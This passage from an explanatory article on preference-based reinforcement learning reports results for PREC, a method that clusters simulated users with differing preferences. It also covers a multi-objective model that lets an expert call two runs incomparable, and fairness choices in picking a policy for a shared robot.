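| Cluster the segments that users liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Estimate each user's weights, given the three true qualities, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's advantage is small with two groups and large with five, even over a method that is given the qualities that matter. The other methods describe each user separately before grouping the users, so errors from sparse labels carry over into the groups.

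In the second test, Kim and colleagues trained policies and calculated how well each one suited the users it served. They compared PREC with a single pooled policy, a separate policy for every user, Xue and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, and a reward model with a learned code for each user. Users gave 50 or 100 labels each, depending on the body. With three or five groups and no labelling errors, PREC scored highest or close to it on most bodies, whether measured by the average across users, the worst-off 30%, or the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. This mostly held when errors altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Xue and colleagues' method tended to beat the single pooled policy but not PREC, as one would expect when users want different things.

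The next table shows PREC's results averaged over two, three and five groups. The last column shows a version without the pretrained features and the 0.05 weight.

| Body | Average user | Worst-off 30% | Worst-off 30%, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Ant | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Walker | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

PREC helped the worst-off users a lot on Walker but only slightly elsewhere, and it still served them poorly on Ant. At least one entry in the full results must be wrong, because the simpler version's geometric mean on Ant is listed as 0.421, above its average of 0.413, which is mathematically impossible.

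The best approach also depends on how many labels each user gives. On Hopper, with 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better overall than pooling or individual policies. With 500, individual policies had the highest average and geometric mean. The pooled policy served the worst-off users surprisingly well when labels were scarce, but much worse as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500, possibly because a policy learns what everyone agrees on, such as not falling over, from a few labels and the majority's particular taste from more.

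PREC is promising for products with many users who each give little feedback, but these tests involved no real people or robots. Kim and colleagues also had to adapt the competing methods to good-or-bad labels and offline training, which may have weakened those methods.

The result also depends on the kind of label. In the kitchen example, if everyone calls a movement good when they rate it above 4, the gentle movement gets 100% approval and the fast one gets 60%, so gentle wins even when all the labels are pooled. With a threshold of 5.5, fast wins by 60% to 40%. Good-or-bad labels can therefore reveal strong dislikes that comparisons hide, but only if people use similar thresholds, and all of PREC's simulated users had the same one.

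### One expert with several objectives

A single expert who cares about both speed and gentleness faces a similar conflict, but between objectives rather than users. The 2017 survey left open the problem of how to learn from incomparable runs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* proposes a model for this that allows four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

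Let $\delta_i$ be the first run's lead on objective $i$ and $\bar\delta$ the average lead. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first better: $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$;
- second better: $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$;
- equal: $\alpha$;
- incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$.

The last score is high when the objectives conflict, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the expert is to that conflict. The table uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

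| Lead in speed, gentleness | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 4, 0 | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4, −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats both of the last two rows as 50:50 choices. Here the answer "incomparable" is evidence of a trade-off between objectives, so the system can learn a separate reward for each objective and offer a range of policies.

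How much a method can learn from the experts' answers depends on the number of objectives. With enough varied comparisons and known features, the answers always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one, except for which is which and how large the conflict between them is. The size of the conflict remains unknown because a sensitive expert facing a small conflict gives the same answers as an insensitive one facing a large conflict. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

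In a small grid world, a synthetic expert answered 5,000 comparisons of an agent that should reach a target in one corner and spend time in the top row. The method recovered both objectives well. When the expert's preferences also included avoiding obstacles, the method mixed part of the obstacle penalty into the other two learned objectives, and the top-row objective wrongly rewarded being at the target.

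The policies are less affected than the rewards. With two objectives and unlimited data, if a policy is best for some positive weighting of the learned objectives, no other policy is better on one true objective without being worse on the other. With three objectives, this guarantee holds exactly only when the weights are nearly equal. With more than three, the model may classify two runs as incomparable even though one is better on every objective. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

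This advance on the 2017 problem is mainly theoretical. In the model, incomparability comes from conflicting objectives, but a person might also decline to answer because the clip is unclear. Asking about each quality separately, as in Freeform Preference Learning, would identify each objective.

### Choices that depend on values

Even with perfect knowledge of every user's preferences, someone would still have to decide which measure to use when choosing a policy for a shared robot. Suppose one policy gives six users a utility of 9 and four users a utility of 3, while another gives all ten a utility of 6. The first has the higher average (6.6 against 6), but the second is better for the worst-off users and has a slightly higher geometric mean (6 against 5.8).

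All three measures also assume that a utility of 6 means the same for every user. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which option they prefer, so even truthful comparisons can't establish a common scale. Kim and colleagues could measure welfare because they had given every simulated user a score between 0 and 1. With real users, a designer could rescale everyone's utilities to the same range, but that is a decision about fairness, and it would count a mild preference as much as a fear of being hit by the arm.

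The number of policies raises a similar question. Tests can show how much a fourth policy would help the people it serves and how much work it would take to validate, but not whether helping three people justifies that work. Who gets to label also matters, because none of these methods gives any weight to a visitor to the kitchen who has never labelled a segment, even if the arm swings past them.
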